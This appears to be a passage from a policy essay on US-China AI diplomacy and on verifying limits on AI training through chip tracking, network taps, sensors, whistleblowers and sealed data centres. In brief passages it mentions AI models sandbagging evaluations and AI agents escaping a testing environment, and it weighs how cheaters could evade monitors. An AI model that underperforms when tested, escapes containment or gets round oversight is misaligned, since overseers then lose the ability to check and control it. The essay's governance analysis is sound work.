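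Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters reported, via AsiaOne, that tariff cuts and the trade truce were left for that meeting. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, which gives both sides a reason to put trade first. The G20 is an unlikely place for an AI agreement because, according to Stan, the United States, as host, has asked the group not to govern AI.

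### What can rivals do with little trust?

One suggestion is to start where agreement is easy. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, argued for starting with farm trade because early results can build mutual trust. Turobov, Coyle and Harding apply a similar idea to AI in *Moving beyond competition*. They recommend cooperating in specific fields, including agriculture, education, health, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity, before trying to agree on broad principles.

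Their evidence is weaker for rival countries than for friendly ones. They analysed 714 policy documents from four international organisations, but about 70% came from NATO and the OECD, neither of which includes China. Cybersecurity also seems a difficult place for the United States and China to start, since each accuses the other of hacking. What the partners would learn from a project matters more than its field in deciding whether it is safe to share.

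*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) covers four areas of research: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations of models. For each area, Bucknall and colleagues considered whether joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They judged verification and protocols the most promising for cooperation.

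The table applies their criteria to four steps Washington and Beijing could take next. The ratings are rough, and a project's details could change any of them.

| Step | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Very little | Very little | Some | Some |
| Shared testing methods | Little | Some | Little for procedures, much for dangerous test material | Some |
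| Joint safety research | Possibly a lot | Possibly a lot | Depends on access to models | Little |
| Joint work on verification tools | Little | Little | Some | Possibly a lot |

Incident notices are a good option because a government can warn that a system has escaped without explaining how to build it. The main risk is revealing a weakness in a company's security. The sender could reduce that risk by describing the effects first and withholding the cause until the developer has fixed the flaw.

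The two countries could share a testing procedure but keep their test questions to themselves. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. A laboratory that gives it one attempt has a 20% chance of seeing it succeed, while a laboratory that gives it ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success, so the two could correctly report different results for the same model. The two governments could agree on the number of attempts without exchanging questions about making a pathogen, which Bucknall and colleagues warn could leak sensitive national security information.

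Safety research is hard to share because methods for controlling a model can also make it more useful. Training models on human feedback, for example, grew partly out of safety research and helped turn them into successful commercial chatbots. Work on containing an escaped agent would probably be safer to share than work on making a model follow complicated instructions.

Verification tools are useful only if both sides believe the results. China would have good reason to distrust an American device in its data centres, and the United States would feel the same about a Chinese one. Engineers from both countries could design a tool together, with each side examining every part. They could do this before their governments agreed on any limit for the tool to check, which would save time if an agreement later became urgent. One side could still plant a flaw that the other misses, so each would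 need to build and test its own copy.

### What unofficial talks have produced

Scientists and former officials can hold meetings, often called track-two diplomacy, to explore ideas that would be awkward for governments to propose. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a series of these meetings on AI and security since 2019, and participants have worked on a shared glossary of terms. In 2023 experts from American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, met Chinese counterparts privately in Geneva, as the Financial Times reported the following January.

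The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, have published the most specific proposals. Participants have included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. It should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.

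In Venice that September, the group asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on safety and verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that others could verify and for developers to provide evidence of safety before deploying powerful models.

These statements show that leading scientists in both countries can describe the same dangers in the same words. They are much weaker evidence about the two governments, because the organisers invite people who already take the risks seriously, and none of the participants can make commitments for a state. Xi's call for AI to remain under human control resembles the scientists' language, but the resemblance doesn't prove they persuaded him.

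The red lines could still save officials some work. The incident channel has no list of events that require a warning, and self-copying without approval or an autonomous cyberattack would be obvious candidates. Negotiators would have to define them more precisely, for instance by deciding how much damage counts as serious and whether a failed attempt requires a warning.

### When does a small step show good faith?

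The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a gesture builds trust between states when a trustworthy state would be willing to make it but an untrustworthy one would lose too much by making it. Such a gesture is a costly signal. Cheap talk is a statement that either kind of state would be equally willing to make.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 50% chance that China would honour a limit on training. Suppose also that China would be 90% likely to take a certain step if it planned to honour the limit, but only 30% likely if it planned to cheat. Seeing China take the step should then raise the American estimate to 75%, above the two-thirds needed for restraint in the stag hunt described earlier. If China were equally likely to take the step in either case, the estimate would stay at 50%.

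Keeping a small agreement is often weak evidence that a country will keep a larger one, because a country that plans to cheat can gain more by waiting until the stakes are higher. Suppose two countries start with an easy agreement and move on to a harder one only if both have kept the first. Under the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a country gets 4 when both hold back, 5 when it cheats alone and 2 when both race. If the first agreement carries a tenth of the total stakes, a cheat gets 4.9 by keeping it and breaking the second, but only 2.3 by breaking the first, since both countries then race. With these payoffs, a cheat would prefer to break the first agreement only if it carried more than three-quarters of the stakes.

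A first step that large would be reckless for a country that didn't yet trust its rival. Kydd also recognised that a gesture must be large enough to convince the rival but small enough for an honest state to risk. One of his main cases is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops. The cuts made a surprise attack on Western Europe harder, so a leader planning one would have been very reluctant to make them.

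By this standard, most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed is weak evidence of their intentions. A government that meant to automate its forces could promise human involvement in major military decisions as readily as one that did not, because outsiders can't see how its commanders decide. Setting up the incident channel also requires almost no sacrifice. Using it could be stronger evidence, especially if a government promptly reported an embarrassing accident that its rival would not otherwise have discovered.

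Stronger signals would have to make racing harder. China could let foreign experts count the chips in one of its large data centres. The United States could make the offer on chip controls described earlier, or delay a large training run under outside observation. A delay would set back a country hoping to race ahead much more than one that already intended to hold back.

Talks between Washington and Beijing can reduce confusion even if neither side can verify what the other says. If both governments want to avoid a clash over a runaway AI agent, neither gains by lying about which office to call. They need shared definitions and working phone numbers more than proof that the other side is trustworthy. Trust becomes the main difficulty when one side could gain by deceiving the other, for example by hiding a training run.

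### Can talking do harm?

Critics of dialogue worry that governments will use it as a substitute for action, and there is some evidence for this. Thirty months after the Geneva talks, the two governments had not published a definition of an AI incident, and KJZZ observed that Trump's November trip led mostly to agreements to keep talking. Leaders can announce a dialogue, take credit for it and postpone the decisions that would require them to give something up. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, warned in The Straits Times against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change.

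But ending the talks would not by itself produce regulation. Trump opposed strict AI rules before the dialogue existed, and the September agreement does not prevent either country from regulating its own companies. The objection is stronger against talks without deadlines. If officials had to publish a list of reportable incidents by a fixed date, outsiders could see whether the talks were making progress.

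The other worry is that a rival will learn too much. China is behind on most measures, so American officials have more to lose from an open exchange about how models work. The criteria used by Bucknall and colleagues partly address this, because the two governments can use them to choose subjects that require sharing little technical knowledge. Some risk would remain, since a list of tests can reveal which abilities a government fears, and experts who meet regularly may say more than they intend.

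A joint drill would avoid most of these problems. Washington could send Beijing a notice about a fictional escaped AI agent, and Beijing could do the same a month later. Both would learn how long a warning took to reach someone with authority to act, and neither would have to discuss a real model. A failed drill would show them that the channel was not ready for an actual emergency, though even a successful one would be little evidence of how either government would behave if it could gain by cheating.

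## Could each side tell whether the other was complying?

A limit on AI needs far more checking than an agreement to exchange warnings. Each side's chance of noticing cheating depends partly on what the agreement limits, because counting chips and testing a model require different evidence.

| What the agreement limits | What a verifier must find out | Main evidence | Biggest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
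| Chip stocks | Who has the chips and where they are | Factory and sales records, site visits | Chips that companies sold before tracking began |
| Size of training runs | How much computing went into each model | Computer logs, power and network measurements, repeats of part of the work | Undeclared data centres |
| Dangerous capabilities | What a particular model can do | Tests on the model itself | Weak tests, or tests on the wrong model |
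| Uses | What every copy of a model is doing | Monitoring wherever the model runs | Small-scale use |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines the first three of these limits. To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips there and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Alternatively, each chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Inspections could begin at once, whereas remote checks would probably need chips with better protection against tampering.

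To check compliance with a limit on capabilities, the verifier has to confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer actually uses. A secure area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved could help. But the tests are still immature. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability, among the open problems.

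In their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues also rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify a project that pools members' resources, because the members would see how the project used those resources. On this view, even a joint AGI project would be fairly easy to check.

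Confirming that no member was running a second project at home would be much harder, because it would require verifying compliance with rules on what data centres compute. Harack and colleagues consider this infeasible today but feasible after the five years. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the verifier's task into four questions. Did a developer do the computing it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Were its known data centres used for anything else? Does it have undeclared data centres? A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check. The paper describes six sources of evidence, or "layers", for answering the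 questions, but only for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

Security features in chips could let a verifier check how a developer had produced a model. A chip would record which code and data it used and sign a digital certificate confirming the record. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the necessary features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic. But the United States would have to trust Chinese chips, and researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies came to light in 2024. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

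Network taps are separate devices that could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Computers that both sides trust could then compare the sample with the declared work. Engineers could add simple taps to existing data centres, but the most thorough version would need redesigned networking hardware. The verifier would also need the key to any encrypted data.

**Physical sensors.** Meters could measure the chips' power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. The verifier would use these readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done, and check whether the declared work accounted for it. It would also repeat random parts of that work on its own computers to test whether the declarations were genuine. The sensors can be simple, but the estimates are imprecise. At a site with 200,000 chips, an error of 5% equals the work of 10,000 chips.

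**Whistleblowers.** A formal programme could let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the verifier regularly in person. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 insiders had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 insiders, it would be 18%. A government that watched its employees closely could make all of them less likely to report violations, and the number of insiders may fall as AI takes over more of the research.

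**Interviews.** Inspectors could ask staff a narrow set of agreed questions and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Interviews are inexpensive and have been common in other fields, but their reliability depends on how well people can lie. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for this purpose because governments could abuse them.

**National intelligence.** Spy agencies already collect evidence without the other side's consent, through informants, intercepted communications and computer networks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Other members of an AI agreement would find it harder to check an accusation based on secret sources. Smaller states might have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other, and both have strong reasons to do so.

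If three of these layers each had a 40% chance of revealing a violation, and they failed independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one revealed it. Baker and colleagues describe all six as largely independent. But taps and sensors work only at sites the verifier already knows about.

The technical layers deal with undeclared sites by tracking chips from the factory onwards, or by using locks that stop chips from doing forbidden work. Both are much harder to apply to chips already in use, so the early search for undeclared sites would depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Satellite images and company records could help, but Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements because a determined state could evade them.

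### How close are the tools to working?

Baker and colleagues think that methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but that states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of development, but they stress that inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. If so, a government that wanted an agreement soon could have one if it let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

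Harack and colleagues think states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, if they installed purpose-built devices and set up a data centre that both sides trusted to run the checks. They reach this view under pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military uses. Baker and colleagues set small clusters aside, so the two reports' conclusions are not directly comparable.

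These forecasts depend on work that had barely begun when the reports appeared. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of monitoring devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described international proposals as dependent on tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade". The missing tools included meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run had followed the rules.

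Some researchers are now building parts of such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a gateway that would use network taps to capture an AI cluster's traffic for later checks. The captured traffic could help show whether a developer's declarations were true, but the design does not address undeclared data centres.

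Two companies had gone further by mid-2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the chips' work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat that equipment and publishes its findings, including failures.

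Amodo reports no results from either project. A rack typically holds a few dozen chips, but a large data centre may hold hundreds of thousands, so success with a rack would still leave a lot to prove about a data centre. Lucid's project is the more useful test for an agreement between rivals because the testers are trying to cheat. Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

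### Could a secret training run be noticed?

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, about five times the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. An H100 chip running at about 40% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 289 days, and a cluster of 100,000 in about 29 days. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, the chips would cost about $310 million for the smaller cluster and $3.1 billion for the larger one.

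*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so 100,000 would draw about 100. The same training run would use about 69 gigawatt-hours on either cluster, but the larger cluster would finish it faster and need a much more conspicuous site.

In satellite images, a 10-megawatt data centre's cooling equipment usually looks too large for its building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. The smaller cluster in the example is right at this threshold, and the larger one is well above it.

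Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, but the images do not show what the chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate comes from a single public study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a state could also try to hide larger ones.

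**Energy records.** A steady demand of 10 megawatts would appear in an electricity company's records, if the verifier could see them. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that level. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also use power steadily. If a screening method wrongly flagged 2% of 1,000 innocent sites, inspectors would have 20 false leads. They could resolve these quickly if they had the right to visit, but otherwise each site would remain under suspicion.

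**Supply-chain audits.** Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The smaller cluster would need 1% of that million and the larger one 10%. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China would be enough for 29 of the smaller clusters.

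By itself, an audit of existing chips would therefore be unlikely to expose either run. New chips are much easier to track because so few companies make them and their essential parts. If every new chip were tracked under an agreement, the search for hidden chips would mostly be a one-time task at the start of the agreement.

The difficulty also depends on where negotiators set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would limit training compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the lowest limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10²⁵ operations, while Aguirre and a group led by Miotti would each set it at 10²⁷. The table shows what a 289-day run would need at each level, using the same assumptions as the example.

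| Ceiling, in operations | Chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 100 megawatts |

A stricter ceiling leaves a larger margin of safety but is much harder to enforce by looking for large buildings. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues want to monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Their draft relies on controlling nearly all AI chips, so inspectors would not have to discover each forbidden run from outside.

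### Why do the checks weaken over time?

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After one year, about 3,300 chips could do in 289 days what once took 10,000. The smaller cluster would draw about 3.3 megawatts, well below the level at which the satellite method worked. After two years, about 1,100 chips would be enough.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and the true rate is uncertain. The earlier comparison of GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b suggests that the compute required has fallen by nearly half each year, though the newer model also scored higher.

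A hidden stock of chips becomes more valuable in the same way, so an incomplete count at the start would matter more over time. With threefold yearly gains, 10,000 undeclared chips could, after two years, do work that would have taken 90,000 at the start, even if their owner acquired no more.

If the ceiling fell each year to keep pace, verifiers would have to look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones does.

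Baker and colleagues doubt that states could use verification to withhold a capability forever. They suggest using it to watch the most advanced models, so governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Limits on chip production, and perhaps on expensive experiments with algorithms, could give them more time. Limits on research would be hard to check because a few people can share an idea without using many chips. Scher and colleagues would check compliance with these limits partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

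**Post-training** is additional training that changes or improves a finished model. It can take much less compute than the original training, so the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit for it of 10²³ operations. That is a thousandth of the compute in the example and far too little to detect from a building's size or power supply. A verifier would have to check what known chips are computing or learn about the post-training from people.

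**Inference** means using a trained model, so a limit on training does not restrict it. Scher and Thiergart see some promise in keeping a model's files inside a secure data centre and monitoring everything the model does there. If someone took a copy elsewhere, the verifier could no longer be sure of seeing every use.

Verifiers could also try to ensure that chips meant for inference were not training new models. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting, for example, 128 chips to one another at high speed but giving the group a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. The slow connection would not prevent training small enough to fit inside one group. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the developer's code.

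The violations most likely to escape notice are therefore work at small undeclared sites, training spread over many places, work slightly over the limits at declared sites, and research by small teams. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studies of verification could help evaders. Publishing a device's design lets both sides look for flaws, but it also shows a cheater what they would have to get around. Baker and colleagues suggest making some details public and keeping others confidential.

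### How much certainty is enough?

A verifier needs to catch only serious violations, but early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose it has a 10% chance each month of discovering the 289-day run, and a response takes three months to organise. It would then have to discover the run within the first six and a half months, and the chance of that is about 50%. The 29-day run would finish before any such response, although its larger site might be noticed during construction.

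In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how likely timely detection must be to deter cheating during a pause in AI development. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if the other side detects the violation in time and resumes the race. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than compliance, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

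The same 32% chance of detection might not reassure the other government, since a rival that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting the rival's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. How much certainty governments need therefore depends on whether they trust their rivals to respond to incentives or want protection even against a reckless one.

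The time available to respond also shrinks during a pause. Gan assumes that countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, which a secret project could use. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated from the start. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Discovering a violation after ten months would therefore be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year in.

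Shorter response times require more intensive monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the gains from cooperation after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and the model leaves out the harm from exposing secrets. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader, even temporarily, gives the follower a decisive advantage. If only the first country to finish gained that advantage, the follower would not succeed by cheating in this example.

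A government would also need time to decide what an ambiguous finding meant. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster. If each of those four steps took a month, they would use up most of the 5.7 months available after two years in Gan's example. The two governments could save some of that time by agreeing in advance how quickly each must answer questions and admit inspectors.

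## Could inspectors work without exposing secrets?

Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also learn how to overtake or attack the country they are inspecting. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. If they are right, better methods for detecting secret training runs will make an AI agreement more likely only if those methods also protect the inspected country's secrets.

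### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could in principle save the money by agreeing at the start to the settlement they would otherwise reach after arming. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect whatever it likes. They show that if inspections did no harm, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because complete access would expose any violation at once and the other side could then respond as it would have without a deal.

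But inspections can also harm the inspected state. Inspectors at a military base may find no banned weapons and still learn how to attack the base. A deal therefore requires inspections that make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, but don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both requirements, no deal is possible.

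In the model, one state may arm in secret and the other inspects it, though the main results also hold when both can arm. Leaving out the discount on later gains, the first state will keep the deal if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

*λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that inspectors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the joint gain from the deal, the most the other side could offer as a reward for complying. *G* is what the new weapons would be worth to a side that cheats, compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying to get them.

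Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, holding fixed quantities that the full model links. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If it has a 20% chance, they need at least 88%. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. The two states could then agree to limit the slower programme (10%) but not the faster one (20%), even though inspectors would learn as much from one as from the other.

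Coe and Vaynman's most dramatic case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites belonging to its Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office had concealed the weapons programmes, but Saddam Hussein also lived in the palaces and relied on the office to guard him. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with the plotters.

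American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. Nobody can test that claim, but captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without anyone's permission. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen, and one minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of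 the shortages, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy can change, however. While negotiating a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both came to reject "anytime anywhere" inspections as too revealing. The Americans instead designed a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

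The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure doesn't measure how much of that spending safer inspections could have prevented.

### What an inspector might learn about AI

Some of an AI developer's secrets would help a rival catch up, while others would mainly help it attack. The ratings in the table are rough.

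| What an inspector might learn | Help in catching up | Help in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large | Large |
| Training methods and code | Large | Small |
| Military uses | Some | Large |
| Number and type of chips | Small | Some |
| Data-centre locations and layout | Small | Large for layout, less for location |

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a single theft could wipe out the American lead. Training methods are even easier to carry, because an inspector can remember them without copying any files.

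China has different secrets to protect. An honest count of its chips would show how far behind it is in computing power, much as an inspection would have exposed Britain's empty stores. It could also show which chips were smuggled in and help Washington close the smuggling routes.

Satellites can already find most large data centres, so the layout of their power supply and cooling is more sensitive than their location. Inspectors' floor plans would make it easier to carry out the kind of pre-emptive attack that *The Manhattan Trap* warned of.

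To verify a limit on training, inspectors need to know how much computing went into a model, but not what the model contains or what it is for. The difficulty is establishing the amount of computing without exposing that other information.

### Checking without looking

A traditional solution is a neutral inspector who tells each side only whether the other is complying. But both sides have to trust that inspector, and Iraq's experience with the CIA shows why they might not. AI researchers hope that machines can do most of the work by examining the secret records and reporting only the result.

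The process would begin during training, when the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code that produced each copy from the last. It then puts each record through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the strings to the verifier. The verifier can't reconstruct a file from its string, but changing even one number in the file would change the string. The developer has therefore committed itself to one account of the training without revealing it.

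Later, the verifier picks a few stretches of the training at random. The developer takes the records of those stretches to a sealed data centre that both sides have secured. Computers there check the records against the strings, repeat those stretches and compare each result with the next saved copy. Only the answer, "match" or "no match", leaves the building.

Inspectors can catch false records by checking a small sample. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The 300 yes-or-no answers contain at most 300 bits, while the weights of a trillion-weight model contain about 8 trillion bits, so nobody could reconstruct the model from the answers.

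A cheat could try to forge records that pass such a check. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests to detect data and code designed to do this. Computers can also get slightly different results when they repeat the same AI calculation, so the verifier has to distinguish harmless variation from fraud. And the strings cover only work the developer has declared.

The same kind of facility could let one country test another's model without seeing the weights or revealing its own test questions. Even a yes-or-no result might be sensitive, because learning that a model can shut down a power grid, for example, would give the verifier information of military value. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could do the evaluating, checking complicated properties without passing on what it had read. They note that this depends on favourable progress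 in AI.

Another approach is to attach a device to each chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the developer declared, and control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. An enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it.

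Even if both sides designed the device together, each would have to check that the finished device matched the design. They could scan the circuits of some devices and compare them with the plans, but Baker and colleagues say engineers don't yet have a reliable way to do this.

Parts of such a system already exist. Chipmakers sell processors that can hide a customer's data from the data centre's owner. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic methods of confirming which model was being tested to be available soon, but they doubted that current chips could withstand a determined state. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

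In mid-2026, Amodo and Lucid Computing were still testing monitoring equipment on racks of servers. A sealed data centre that both the United States and China trust remains a proposal, and Scher and Thiergart call the requirement "a tall order".

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

A device that reveals only one fact is of little use if its host suspects it of doing something else. The United States and China have already had a similar argument. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad, to stop smuggling to China. Engineers have demonstrated one method, the timed reply to a server described earlier, with Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

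On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip intended for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and location" features, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

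Nvidia then published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese, stating that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the company also urged American policymakers to abandon proposals for tracking or disabling chips, calling such measures a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

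The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. That month, the industry's trade association objected that the requirements were unproven and might not be feasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

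On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Three days later the Chip Security Act received the last approval it needed from congressional leaders to go into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

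The Act would let companies use inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, and would not allow anyone to switch a chip off. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects. A chip that needs American permission to operate comes close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared, whether or not the allegation about the H20 was true.

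The dispute shows how hard it would be to use the same technology in a treaty. Location checks could help both countries confirm that declared chips stay where they should, but Washington is developing them to keep chips away from China. Beijing would reasonably wonder whether American chips were reporting more than their location.

External devices avoid part of the problem because neither country has to trust the maker of the other's chips. Separating the ability to measure from the ability to disable would also help. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action, which would prevent Washington from shutting down a Chinese data centre by itself.

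### Is AI harder to inspect than weapons?

AI looks worse by Coe and Vaynman's criteria than almost anything they studied. They expect a severe trade-off when a capability is small, quick to produce and hard to tell from civilian products, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. An army can turn a commercial model to military use by giving it different instructions. The same data centre may hold a company's products, its unreleased models and its work for the armed forces. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the related dilemma of states that want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses.

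A leak would also be permanent. A country can move a missile after an inspector has seen it, but it can't take back stolen weights. The devices would also have to withstand attacks by AI systems as well as by people. OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment in July 2026 without a government's help, so a government that used its models to attack a monitoring device might be even more successful. Engineers can't promise perfect security, and either side may refuse anything less if it believes that one failure could make it lose the race.

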